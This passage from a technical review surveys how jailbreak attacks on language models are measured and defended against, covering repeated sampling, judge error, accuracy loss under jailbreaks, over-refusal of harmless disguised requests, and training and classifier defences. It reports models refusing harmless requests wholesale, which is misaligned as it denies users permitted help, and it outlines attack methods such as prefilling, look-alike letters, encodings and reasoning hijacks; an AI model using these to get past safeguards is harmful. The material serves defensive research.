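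Luo and Han also sent Chu and colleagues' requests to Llama 2 7B unchanged, 50 times each, at a high temperature. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on this model with about as many attempts, and most had scored below 60%. Different judges scored the two tests, and mild requests like the one about content creators must have inflated both figures. Still, an attack that uses many attempts should have to beat the plain request sent the same number of times.

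The 64% applies to a single request that has a 5% chance of success on every attempt. Across a set of requests, 5% is an average. If one request in ten succeeds half the time and the other nine never do, the average is still 5%, but 20 attempts raise the success rate only to about 10%. Each failure makes it more likely that the request is one of the hard ones, so the next attempt has less than a 5% chance of success.

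Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If the chance of success varies between requests as Beta($a$, $b$), the expected success rate after $N$ attempts is

$$\text{ASR}_N = 1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+N)}$$

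where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 7.6$, the average chance is again 5%, but 20 attempts give about 41% instead of 64%. For large $N$, the share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks roughly as $N^{-a}$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives the reason for this slow decline. For any one request the chance of failing every time falls exponentially, but a few requests with tiny chances of success hold the average up.

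The success rate on a single attempt doesn't show which attack is more dangerous. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text of a request succeeded less often than a more sophisticated attack with one attempt, but more often with 15. Attempts can also depend on each other, as when an attacker rewrites the prompt after reading a refusal. At temperature 0, repeating a prompt unchanged should produce nearly the same reply each time.

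### The judge

In Nguyen and colleagues' low-resource language tests, keyword matching overstated success partly because Vicuna often translated the request back into English instead of answering it. It did this in 31 of the 50 final replies they reviewed. They also sent each of 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times. The success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by a language model using the StrongREJECT criteria. One author's informal reading of the replies gave about 42%.

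Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to measure whether a reply would be useful to an attacker. It has 313 requests that major developers all prohibit, each specific enough that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. A language model decides whether a reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

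$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A reply with ratings of 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores 0.5.

Five people rated 1,361 replies for comparison with the automated scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored replies an average of 0.48 higher than people did, while StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier scored them only about 0.01 higher. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, keyword matching also tended to rank the jailbreak methods in the wrong order. Its rank correlation with the human ranking was −0.39, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

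Yong and colleagues counted harmful, on-topic replies from GPT-4 to 43% of requests in Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, they got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. Both findings could be right, since a reply can be on topic and still be useless.

Better judges still make mistakes, and these matter most when real successes are rare. If $s$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate for one attempt per request is

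$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times s + \text{FPR} \times (1 - s)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels on two sets of replies. StrongREJECT agreed with people on 89.5% of one set and 93.0% of the other. Only JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, did better, and even its FPR was 5.8% on the first set. Suppose a judge with that FPR recognises 90% of real successes and the true success rate is 2%. The measured rate is then 7.5%, nearly four times too high. Over 20 failed attempts at one request, such a judge would report at least one success about 70% of the time if its errors were independent.

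*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more pessimistic. In its human audit, language-model judges did no better on average than a coin flip when scoring the unusual replies that attacks produce. It attributes some of the reported gains from repeated sampling to judge error. Mu's replies also came from attacks, so a judge's accuracy evidently depends heavily on which attacks and models it scores.

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make an attack look more successful on one of them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true success rate is 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both models. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge more often misses successes on the first model and more often counts failures as successes on the second.

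### The jailbreak tax

StrongREJECT rates whether a reply is convincing, which is easier to judge than whether it is correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem with questions whose answers they could check. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, jailbroke them, and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy that the model loses:

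$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of the original model, before it learned to refuse these questions. $A_{\text{jailbroken}}$ is the jailbroken model's accuracy on only the questions it answered, so refusals don't count as wrong answers.

The jailbreak tax, the share of a model's accuracy lost when it answers under a jailbreak, reached 92% in the worst case. PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by about 91%. Fine-tuning and filling the prompt with example exchanges reduced accuracy very little. An attack's success rate did not predict its tax. Nikolić and colleagues also reworded math problems to involve subjects such as bombs. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused these problems, and they compared its jailbroken answers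 with its answers to similar problems about unicorns and potions. Some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

Disguising a request can degrade a model's answers just as much. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using two attacks that split up the request and obfuscate the reply. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

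The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Opus 4 normally scores 49 points above that, but it scored only 7 points above it under the harsher attack and 24 under the milder one. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the disguise. A developer could be somewhat reassured if every disguise reduced accuracy as much as the harsher one, because an attacker would get answers little better than guesses. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably find others that reduce it less.

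Stronger models also seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, on five tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% with its thinking set to maximum length. In the transcripts they examined, accuracy closely tracked whether the model had decoded the question. The loss was larger on GPQA Diamond (21.8% across all models) than on a biology test that mostly requires recall (12.0%).

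Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger Llama models. The attacks that reduced performance most in their tests surrounded the question with invented context, which may distract a strong model as much as a weak one, whereas a stronger model can decode a cipher more reliably. Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, used harmless questions, and reported the best result from ten prompting strategies for each jailbreak. Most of their jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's filters. In a preliminary trial on a longer task for an AI agent, some of the jailbreaks still reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. Jailbreaks may therefore still reduce performance on complex work, but developers can't rely on this to make a successful jailbreak harmless.

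### Models that refuse harmless requests too

Low success rates can mislead as well. A model that refuses everything in unusual characters gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, even if it has no idea which requests are harmful. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested for this by sending harmless requests through the same disguise. They used 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench collection and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, and measured the harm gap:

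$$\Delta = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}}$$

where each $r$ is a refusal rate. A model that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one has a harm gap of 1. If it refuses both equally often, the gap is 0.

Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They disguised requests by replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic look-alikes and putting the result into a template with a note that the request was encoded.

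| | Plain text: harmful refused | Plain text: harmless refused | Harm gap | Look-alikes: harmful refused | Look-alikes: harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 0.81 | 91% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 0.79 | 93% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 0.37 | 91% | 63% | 0.28 |

In plain text, Llama and Qwen behaved almost identically. Under the disguise, both still refused over 90% of the harmful requests, but Llama refused harmless requests just as often, so its refusals no longer depended on harm. Qwen still largely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, yet a conventional test would rate Llama slightly safer. Mistral also began to refuse most of the harmless requests. Judged only by its refusals of harmful requests, which rose from 38% to 91%, it would seem to have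 become much safer.

The judge, a language model, also counted replies as refusals when they only repeated the request or had nothing to do with it. Two other models checked a sample, and one classed 63% of the judge's refusals as replies of this sort, the other 49%. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the gaps without the replies that repeated the request, and the look-alike results hardly changed. The models could also restate most of the disguised requests when asked, so they weren't simply unable to read them. Llama's 99% therefore probably includes many failures to engage with the request as well as explicit refusals, but neither depended on whether the request was harmful.

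### The template and the characters

The disguise changes the letters and also signals to the model that the request is encoded. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues put readable requests into the same template. They reran all three conditions, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

| Harm gap | Plain text | Template only | Template and look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
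| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Most of Llama's loss came from the template, which raised its refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83% even with the letters unchanged. For Qwen, the template made almost no difference, and the look-alike letters caused nearly all the loss. Anyone comparing only plain and encoded requests would have attributed both losses to the encoding. The control is imperfect because the template describes normal letters as encoded text, and a model might react to that mismatch.

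The pattern did not recur with a second encoding, Unicode's bold mathematical letters. Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, a gap of 0.18. Qwen's gap was 0.77, close to its plain-text level, and Tülu's was 0.38. Mistral could not read these letters and refused everything, so its refusals don't indicate whether it recognized harm. The collapse to zero was therefore specific to Llama with the first encoding.

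Llama's results also show why the harm gap can't replace the two refusal rates. Llama had a larger gap with bold letters than with look-alikes, but it failed to refuse 41% of the harmful requests with bold letters, compared with 1% with look-alikes. A model that answers everything also has a harm gap of zero.

Zhang and colleagues then tested Tülu at three stages of its published training. Under the look-alike disguise, refusals of harmful requests fell only slightly, from 99% to 94%, while refusals of harmless ones fell from 79% to 48%, so the harm gap rose from 0.20 to 0.46. A test with only harmful requests would have shown a slight decline in safety instead of this improvement. The plain-text gap rose by almost the same amount, from 0.55 to 0.80, so training did not make the disguise any less damaging.

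All four models are small, and larger ones may be better at telling harmful text from harmless text when it is disguised. With 100 requests per condition, differences below about 15 points are hard to separate from chance. Zhang and colleagues also used the same requests to set their thresholds, choose their encodings and report their results. The study shows that this failure can happen, but not how common it is in frontier models.

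Zhang and colleagues read 11 earlier papers on attacks that transform a request, and only one reported how often models refused harmless text transformed in the same way. Without that figure, a low success rate is hard to interpret. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave almost no harmful replies to split requests, but it may have recognised the harm in them or it may have refused split requests regardless of their content.

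### What a sound test of an encoding needs

A test of an encoding attack needs at least six conditions, because matched harmful and harmless requests must each be tried in plain text, in the template alone and in the full disguise. Researchers should report the refusal rate for every condition as well as the differences between conditions. They also need to check that the model decodes both sets equally well, since it might refuse more of the harmless requests if it understands fewer of them. Using several encodings, and setting any thresholds on separate requests, would show whether a result holds beyond one disguise.

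Researchers should give plain requests as many attempts as disguised ones, use the same sampling settings for both, and report results for one attempt alongside results for many. People should check a sample of the judge's decisions for each model and each encoding, because the errors can differ between them. To learn whether a successful attack yields anything useful, researchers can disguise questions with known answers in the same way and measure how much the model's accuracy drops.

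## Training refusals that hold beyond the opening words

If safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, a natural fix is to train the model on what comes after them. Qi and colleagues did this with safety recovery examples, which begin as a harmful reply and then switch to a refusal. For the reading-club assistant, such an example might start with "The murderer turns out to be" and continue with "I cannot reveal how the novel ends". The resulting text is barely coherent, so neither annotators nor the model would normally produce it.

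### Examples that turn back to a refusal

Each example contains a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $h$ and a refusal $r$. Training minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful reply. Those tokens appear only as context, so the model doesn't learn to write them. $k$ is 0 half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and a random number from 1 to 100 otherwise. To preserve the model's everyday behaviour, the second term trains it on harmless instructions $x'$ paired with replies $y'$ that the original model wrote. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2, which meant 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones in each batch.

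They could not repeat Meta's safety training from the start, so they fine-tuned the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Attack success rate | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG string, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG string, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Many sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
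| Many sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The drop for prefilling is the least surprising because the training examples resemble the attack, although the test requests were new and a different jailbroken model had written the harmful openings. When Lyu and colleagues instead fine-tuned this model on ordinary refusals of the same 256 requests, it was still easy to jailbreak by prefilling.

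GCG is a harder test because it changes the request and lets the model write the whole reply. A model that can recover from an agreeable opening can refuse later in the reply, but the attack still succeeded 18% to 19% of the time.

General quality fell slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The effect on over-refusal seems to vary between models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested recovery-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words. Over-refusal rose for Llama but fell slightly for Gemma, from 14.0% of the requests to 12.8%.

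Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the trained model's refusals, although in several cases it led to fewer harmful replies than it did with the original model. Harmless fine-tuning did less damage than before in Qi and colleagues' tests, but the ability to recover may be fragile. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the recovery-trained Gemma refused 90% of the time after a 100-token harmful opening, but only 10% of the time after 50 steps of ordinary instruction training. Recovery training also didn't help Gemma against AutoDAN, which evolves the wording around a request. AutoDAN succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 92% on the original model.

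Qi and colleagues did not test encoded or split requests. Recovery training might help when a request in Base64 gets a reply in plain English, because the harmful text would then resemble the training examples. It seems less likely to help when the reply is also encoded.

### Harmful text at any position

Recovery training works best in the situation it was designed for, and a harmful passage inserted partway through a refusal bypassed it more often than one at the start. To address this, Lyu and colleagues propose adversarial safety alignment, which looks for the point in a refusal where the model is most vulnerable and trains it at that point.

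For each harmful request, they cut a refusal off at 32 random positions and add the first 50 tokens of a harmful reply at each cut. They then score every partial reply $\tau$ by

$$\Phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\log \pi_\theta(h' \mid \tau) \;-\; \max_{c \in C}\, \frac{1}{|c|}\log \pi_\theta(c \mid \tau)$$

where $h'$ is the next $T$ tokens of the harmful reply and $C$ is a set of four stock refusal openings. Dividing by length gives an average per token, so the two terms are comparable. Suppose that after one cut the model gives the harmful tokens a typical probability of 0.5 and the best refusal opening 0.05. The score is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. After another cut the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, and the score is only about 0.7. Training uses the first cut and raises the probability of the refusal from there.

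| Attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Recovery training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 25 harmful tokens inserted into a refusal | 18.4% | 2.7% |
| 100 tokens inserted | 34.3% | 5.9% |
| 25 tokens prefilled | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| 100 tokens prefilled | 20.9% | 21.2% |

The new training made insertion succeed much less often but gave no extra protection against prefilling. On Gemma-2-9B, prefilling 100 tokens succeeded 29.2% of the time after the new training, compared with 22.6% after recovery training. This may be because the cuts are spread evenly over the refusal, so the model is rarely trained to recover from harmful text at the very beginning. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained on positions picked at random, so it is unclear how much the search for the worst position contributes.

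The benefit extended to attacks that change the request. On 200 HarmBench requests, GCG's success rate fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. The success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt, fell from 7.5% to 1.0%. Both reductions were measured against the original Llama, so ordinary recovery training might have achieved much of the same effect.

Lyu and colleagues report no over-refusal figures, and their main tests would not detect over-refusal. The tests check only for refusal phrases, so a model that produced them indiscriminately would score well. The harmless instructions in the training data should discourage this, but confirming it would require a test on harmless requests. The attacks did not include encoded or split requests.

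### Changing the order of the examples

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, kept the usual kind of preference data and changed the order in which the model sees it. They used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a safe reply $y^+$ and an unsafe one $y^-$. To estimate how hard a pair is, they let the untrained model answer the request and compared its answer $\hat{y}$ with both replies:

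$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^-})$$

Here $e$ is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the cosine is higher when two texts are more alike. A high $m$ means the model's answer is already similar to the safe reply, so the pair is easy.

Training then goes through three stages of increasing difficulty. Within each stage, the share of examples available at step $t$ of $T$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{t/T}$, so half are available after a quarter of the stage and the hardest are added slowly. The loss rewards improvement over a frozen reference copy of the model. Between stages, the newly trained model replaces that copy as the baseline.

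Compared with the same training in random order, the curriculum reduced harmful replies to three sets of plain requests from 23.5% to 9.9%, averaged over three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The average success rate of five attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. With 20 prefilled tokens, the success rate fell from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3-8B and from 41.6% to 29.1% on Llama-3-8B. These models therefore remained far easier to attack by prefilling than Qi and colleagues' Llama, which was trained to recover. On plain requests, a single-stage version that only enlarged the pool gradually produced 9.7 points of the 13.6-point reduction, so much of the benefit came without replacing the reference copy.

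Kumar and colleagues also measured how much training reduced the probability of each token in an unsafe reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction in log probability rose from 3.3 to 9.0, so a typical token became about 8,000 times less likely instead of 27 times. The effect therefore reached well beyond the opening. But direct preference optimization trains the model to lower the probability of unsafe replies. A model can also become very unlikely to write one harmful text and still write another, so the prefilling results are better evidence of how the model behaves.

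Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at about 1% or less, and scores on the general knowledge test MMLU fell by one to three points. However, both the gains and the low over-refusal come from the main experiments, which used models whose refusals had already been removed. On the ordinary releases, which already gave few harmful replies, safety stayed the same or improved slightly.

The method also reduced harmful replies on subjects with little training data. On subjects that each made up less than 5% of the data, the rate of harmful replies fell from 29.7% to 7.5%. This is nearly the same proportional drop as on better-covered subjects, where the rate fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. None of the five attacks encodes or splits a request, so these results cover only readable text.

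Kumar and colleagues found a more basic problem in the data. In one widely used safety collection, annotators had chosen the less harmful of two bad answers, and a judge model classed 82.2% of the preferred replies as unsafe. In another, where annotators had rewarded helpfulness, 87.2% of the rejected replies were safe. Training on such pairs without filtering them can teach a model to prefer answering over refusing. Filtering left only 10,931 of 92,840 pairs, and both the curriculum and the random-order training used these.

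### Checking the reply partway through

Any-Depth Alignment does not change the model's weights. A chat model normally computes whether to refuse at the control tokens that open its turn, and Zhang and colleagues reinsert these tokens partway through the reply. This returns the model to the position where it learned to refuse, with any harmful text it has already written included in the context.

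In the first of two versions, software periodically copies the unfinished reply, inserts the control tokens into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If a refusal appears, the software returns it and ends the reply. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original reply continues. In the second version, a linear probe reads the model's activation at the inserted tokens and stops the reply if it detects harm. The probe was more than 99.5% accurate on conversations left out of its training. Probes that read the activation at the last word of the reply were consistently worse.

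The main test prefilled much longer harmful text than earlier studies had. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B with 500 prefilled tokens:

| | AdvBench requests refused | HEx-PHI requests refused | Harmless XSTest requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4% | 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 47.0% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its reply was harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% |
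| Inserted tokens, new text | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% |
| Inserted tokens, probe | 100% | 99.7% | 0.4% |

The last column counts the model's own refusals in the first two rows and false alarms by the added check in the others. A service using the probe would still have the original model's 14.0% over-refusal rate, plus any false alarms on the remaining prompts.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of requests after a 100-token harmful opening. Inserting the control tokens and letting the model continue writing raised the refusal rate to over 95%, even after a 500-token opening. The method relies on the model's existing safety training, so this version worked less well on models with weak refusals, such as a small DeepSeek model. The probe still worked on the DeepSeek model, which suggests that the model represented the harm without acting on it.

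The probe also reduced the average success of four prompt attacks on Gemma from over 50% to 2%. It worked almost as well after harmless fine-tuning, and after harmful fine-tuning it still stopped about 90% of harmful replies with 100-token openings. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the reply is. But some harmful text can reach the user before a check stops the reply, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can switch the checks off. An attacker who knows about the probe might also search for wording that the probe scores low.

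Zhang and colleagues' attacks rewrite requests or add text to them, but do not encode or split them. A probe that checks the reply may have an advantage against encoded or split requests, because a plain-English answer reveals its content even when the request did not. If the answer is also in a cipher, the probe may lose its signal, as the "gate" did in Frank's experiments.

### A decision in place of a refusal opening

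*ShallowDefend* still lets a few early tokens determine the rest of the reply, but uses them to state a decision. Before each reply, the model writes a line assessing what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm, then a line stating whether to comply or refuse.

The researchers built each training conversation from a request they knew to be harmful or harmless, so a simple rule can set the reward. The model earns 1 if its final decision is right and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. If no reply were required, the model could earn the full reward by writing only the decision. In another version of the training, a classifier judges the reply, and the model has a third option of redirecting the user to something safe.

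| Results with the rule-based reward | Llama-3.1-8B: before | after | Qwen3-8B: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five test sets | 59.9% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 93.4% |
| Safe replies to attacks written by people | 38.0% | 58.5% | 22.3% | 75.2% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSB | 30.0% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

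The attacks spread a harmful aim over several messages that each look innocent, which makes this test the closest of those discussed so far to payload splitting. Three of the five test sets also contain kinds of attack that were not in the training data. But these attacks mostly hide a purpose or reveal it gradually, and don't ask the model to join fragments of text. The researchers also replayed fixed scripts, so no attacker could respond to a refusal.

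The training had a considerable drawback, as both trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB, a second set of requests that only look unsafe. *ShallowDefend* describes this drawback more mildly, as "somewhat higher over-refusal". Part of the gain in safety may therefore come from refusing more requests of every kind. Measuring the harm gap on matched multi-message conversations would show how much.

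Asking the untrained models to use the same format raised their average safety to 66.3% on Llama and 71.8% on Qwen. Training therefore accounts for most of the improvement on Llama but slightly less than half of it on Qwen. The decision also mattered, since the trained Llama was less safe against human-written attacks than the original model when the format kept the assessment but dropped the decision.

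The reply after the decision is still vulnerable. When the researchers forced the decision to be a refusal and then prefilled harmful text after it, safety declined slowly on Llama and much faster on Qwen.

### Reasoning about the policy first

Reasoning models can write far more than a line of reasoning before deciding whether to refuse. OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024 to teach its o-series models to use that reasoning for safety. First, a model is given requests with the relevant safety policy and writes reasoning that applies it. OpenAI keeps the good examples, removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes on the result, so the trained model has to recall the policy itself. Then, during reinforcement learning, a judge model that is given the policy scores the final answers.

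Unlike the methods above, deliberative alignment was published with evidence about encoded requests. In OpenAI's leading example, o1 decodes a disguised request in its reasoning, recognises the trick and refuses. OpenAI also reported that the training carried over to encoded and non-English requests when the safety data contained neither, and that over-refusal fell as resistance to jailbreaks rose. In independent tests, o4-mini nearly always refused requests in simple codes, while DeepSeek-R1 answered about half of them. These results are compatible with OpenAI's, but the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

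Longer reasoning can weaken refusals. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) gave models long, harmless puzzles to work through before a harmful request. The attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on four reasoning models of that year, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In open models, the internal signals connected with refusal weakened as the harmless reasoning grew longer, apparently because the harmful tokens received a smaller share of attention. Decoding a difficult cipher is also a long, harmless-looking task. The same loss of attention might help explain why thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more vulnerable to harder codes in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, though nobody has shown that the two effects have the same cause.

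A model's reasoning also needs protecting, because the model can work out harmful details there before refusing in its answer. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore train on the reasoning as well as the answer. They first fine-tune the model on examples of safety reasoning, then use reinforcement learning with separate rewards for explicitly assessing the request, keeping harmful content out of both reasoning and answer, making the two agree, and offering useful advice. With a single score for the whole response, success on one of these could mask failure on another.

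Safety training can also make a model worse at mathematics or programming, which Sun and colleagues call the safety tax. They train on ordinary reasoning problems at the same time and compare the two gradients, $g_s$ for safety and $g_r$ for reasoning. If these conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, the safety gradient becomes

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r \rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

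For example, if $g_r$ is (1, 0) and $g_s$ is (−3, 4), the corrected gradient is (0, 4). The correction removes only the part of $g_s$ that would have undone progress on reasoning. If the two gradients don't conflict, the method leaves $g_s$ unchanged.

This removes the harm to reasoning only to a first approximation, for small training steps and for the kinds of problem in the training data. It can also discard much of the safety gradient when that gradient conflicts severely with reasoning, so the method favours the reasoning problems that conflict with it least. Sun and colleagues report better safety and less over-refusal than earlier methods, with no loss of general reasoning, on models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. Their harmful training prompts include both plain and adversarial requests, but as with deliberative alignment, the model would have to decode an encoded request before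 assessing it.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

All these methods still train the model to refuse requests it recognises as harmful. In 2025 OpenAI replaced this choice between complying and refusing with what it calls safe completions, and used them to train GPT-5. The reward depends on the content of the reply, and multiplies a score for safety by one for helpfulness:

$$R = s \times h$$

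Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and receives a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while a general answer without the dangerous details might score 0.7 and 1. The general answer earns the highest reward. Trained this way, the reading-club assistant could discuss the clues in the novel without naming the murderer.

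OpenAI designed the method mainly for subjects such as biology and computer security, where a student and an attacker can ask the same question in the same words. It reported that GPT-5 became safer on such questions and more helpful, and that its remaining failures were less severe. Over-refusal should also fall, since the aim is to answer safely wherever possible.

With this approach, a safe reply no longer has to begin with an apology, so banning apologies should be less effective. If the model learns to judge what its answer would give the user, disguising the request should work less well too.

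In *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, GPT-5 was among the most resistant models, but rewriting harmful requests as mathematics problems still raised the attack success rate at least fivefold. GPT-5 differs from the other models in more than its safety training, so the test can't isolate the effect of safe completions. But it does show that a model trained to judge its output can still fail to recognize harm when that output is a solution in mathematical notation.

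## Classifiers that check requests and replies

A chat model has to detect harmful requests and write good answers at the same time. Many developers therefore add a classifier, a separate model that only checks whether the request, the reply or both are harmful. If the classifier flags the exchange, the service can block it even if the chat model did not refuse.

A classifier largely avoids the conflict between following instructions and refusing that refusal suppression exploits. A ban on apologies limits how the chat model can begin its reply, but the classifier doesn't write replies. Prefilling the reply only gives the classifier more harmful text to detect. Token-level smuggling is a bigger problem because a disguised request may be as unfamiliar to the classifier as to the chat model.

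Wei and colleagues argued for safety-capability parity, the principle that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode Base64 will pass an encoded request to a model that can, then pass the encoded answer back to the user. They expected the problem to grow as models learned subtler ways to hide information, such as steganography. Steganography conceals a message inside ordinary-looking text, so human reviewers would struggle to detect it too.

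Full parity could nearly double the computation for each reply, since the checker might have to be as large as the chat model. A smaller checker can instead block whatever it can't read, including Base64, which it can recognise without decoding. But it would then also block a programmer who pastes in a harmless Base64 file, and its harm gap on such text would be zero, like Llama-3.1-8B's under look-alike letters.

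### Treating the text before the model reads it

Some defences change or screen a prompt without judging the request itself. They need little compute, but each covers only a narrow range of attacks.

| Treatment | Works against | Does little against | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising characters | Look-alike letters, invisible characters | Base64, translation, splitting | People who write in other alphabets |
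| Re-tokenizing | Token sequences the tokenizer would never produce | Anything typed into a chat window | Almost nobody |
| Paraphrasing | Optimised strings, odd spellings | Instructions in plain language | Anyone whose exact wording matters |
| Flagging improbable text | Optimised strings, many ciphers | Splitting, fluent translation | People who paste in code or use rare languages |

Unicode's standard compatibility normalisation turns bold mathematical letters into ordinary ones. It does not change a Cyrillic "е", because that is not a variant of the Latin letter. A service therefore needs a separate list of look-alikes. Applying the list only to words that mix alphabets would leave normal Russian text unchanged. Deleting every invisible character would damage Persian text, which uses one of them in ordinary spelling.

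Re-tokenizing restores the canonical tokens, which fully removes any attack based on unusual token boundaries. A service could also split tokens at random to disrupt an optimized string, but this might weaken the model's own refusals, as random segmentation did in Wolf and colleagues' tests.

In paraphrasing, another model rewrites the prompt before the chat model receives it. Optimised strings rarely work after this because their effect depends on exact tokens, but a faithful paraphrase preserves a list of rules against apologising. A Base64 request reaches the chat model as plain English if the paraphrasing model can decode it, and unchanged if that model merely copies it. The rewriting may also lead the chat model to answer a slightly different question from the one a programmer or translator asked.

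Filters for improbable text usually measure perplexity. For a prompt of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

If a small model gives each token of a prompt a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Adding 20 garbled tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each to a 20-token request raises it to about 316, which is easy to detect. Adding the same string to a 400-token prompt raises it only to about 14. A filter can score short passages separately to avoid this dilution, but this makes false alarms over serial numbers or chemical names more likely. Perplexity filters also have little to detect in a request split into fluent fragments.

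### Training a classifier from written rules

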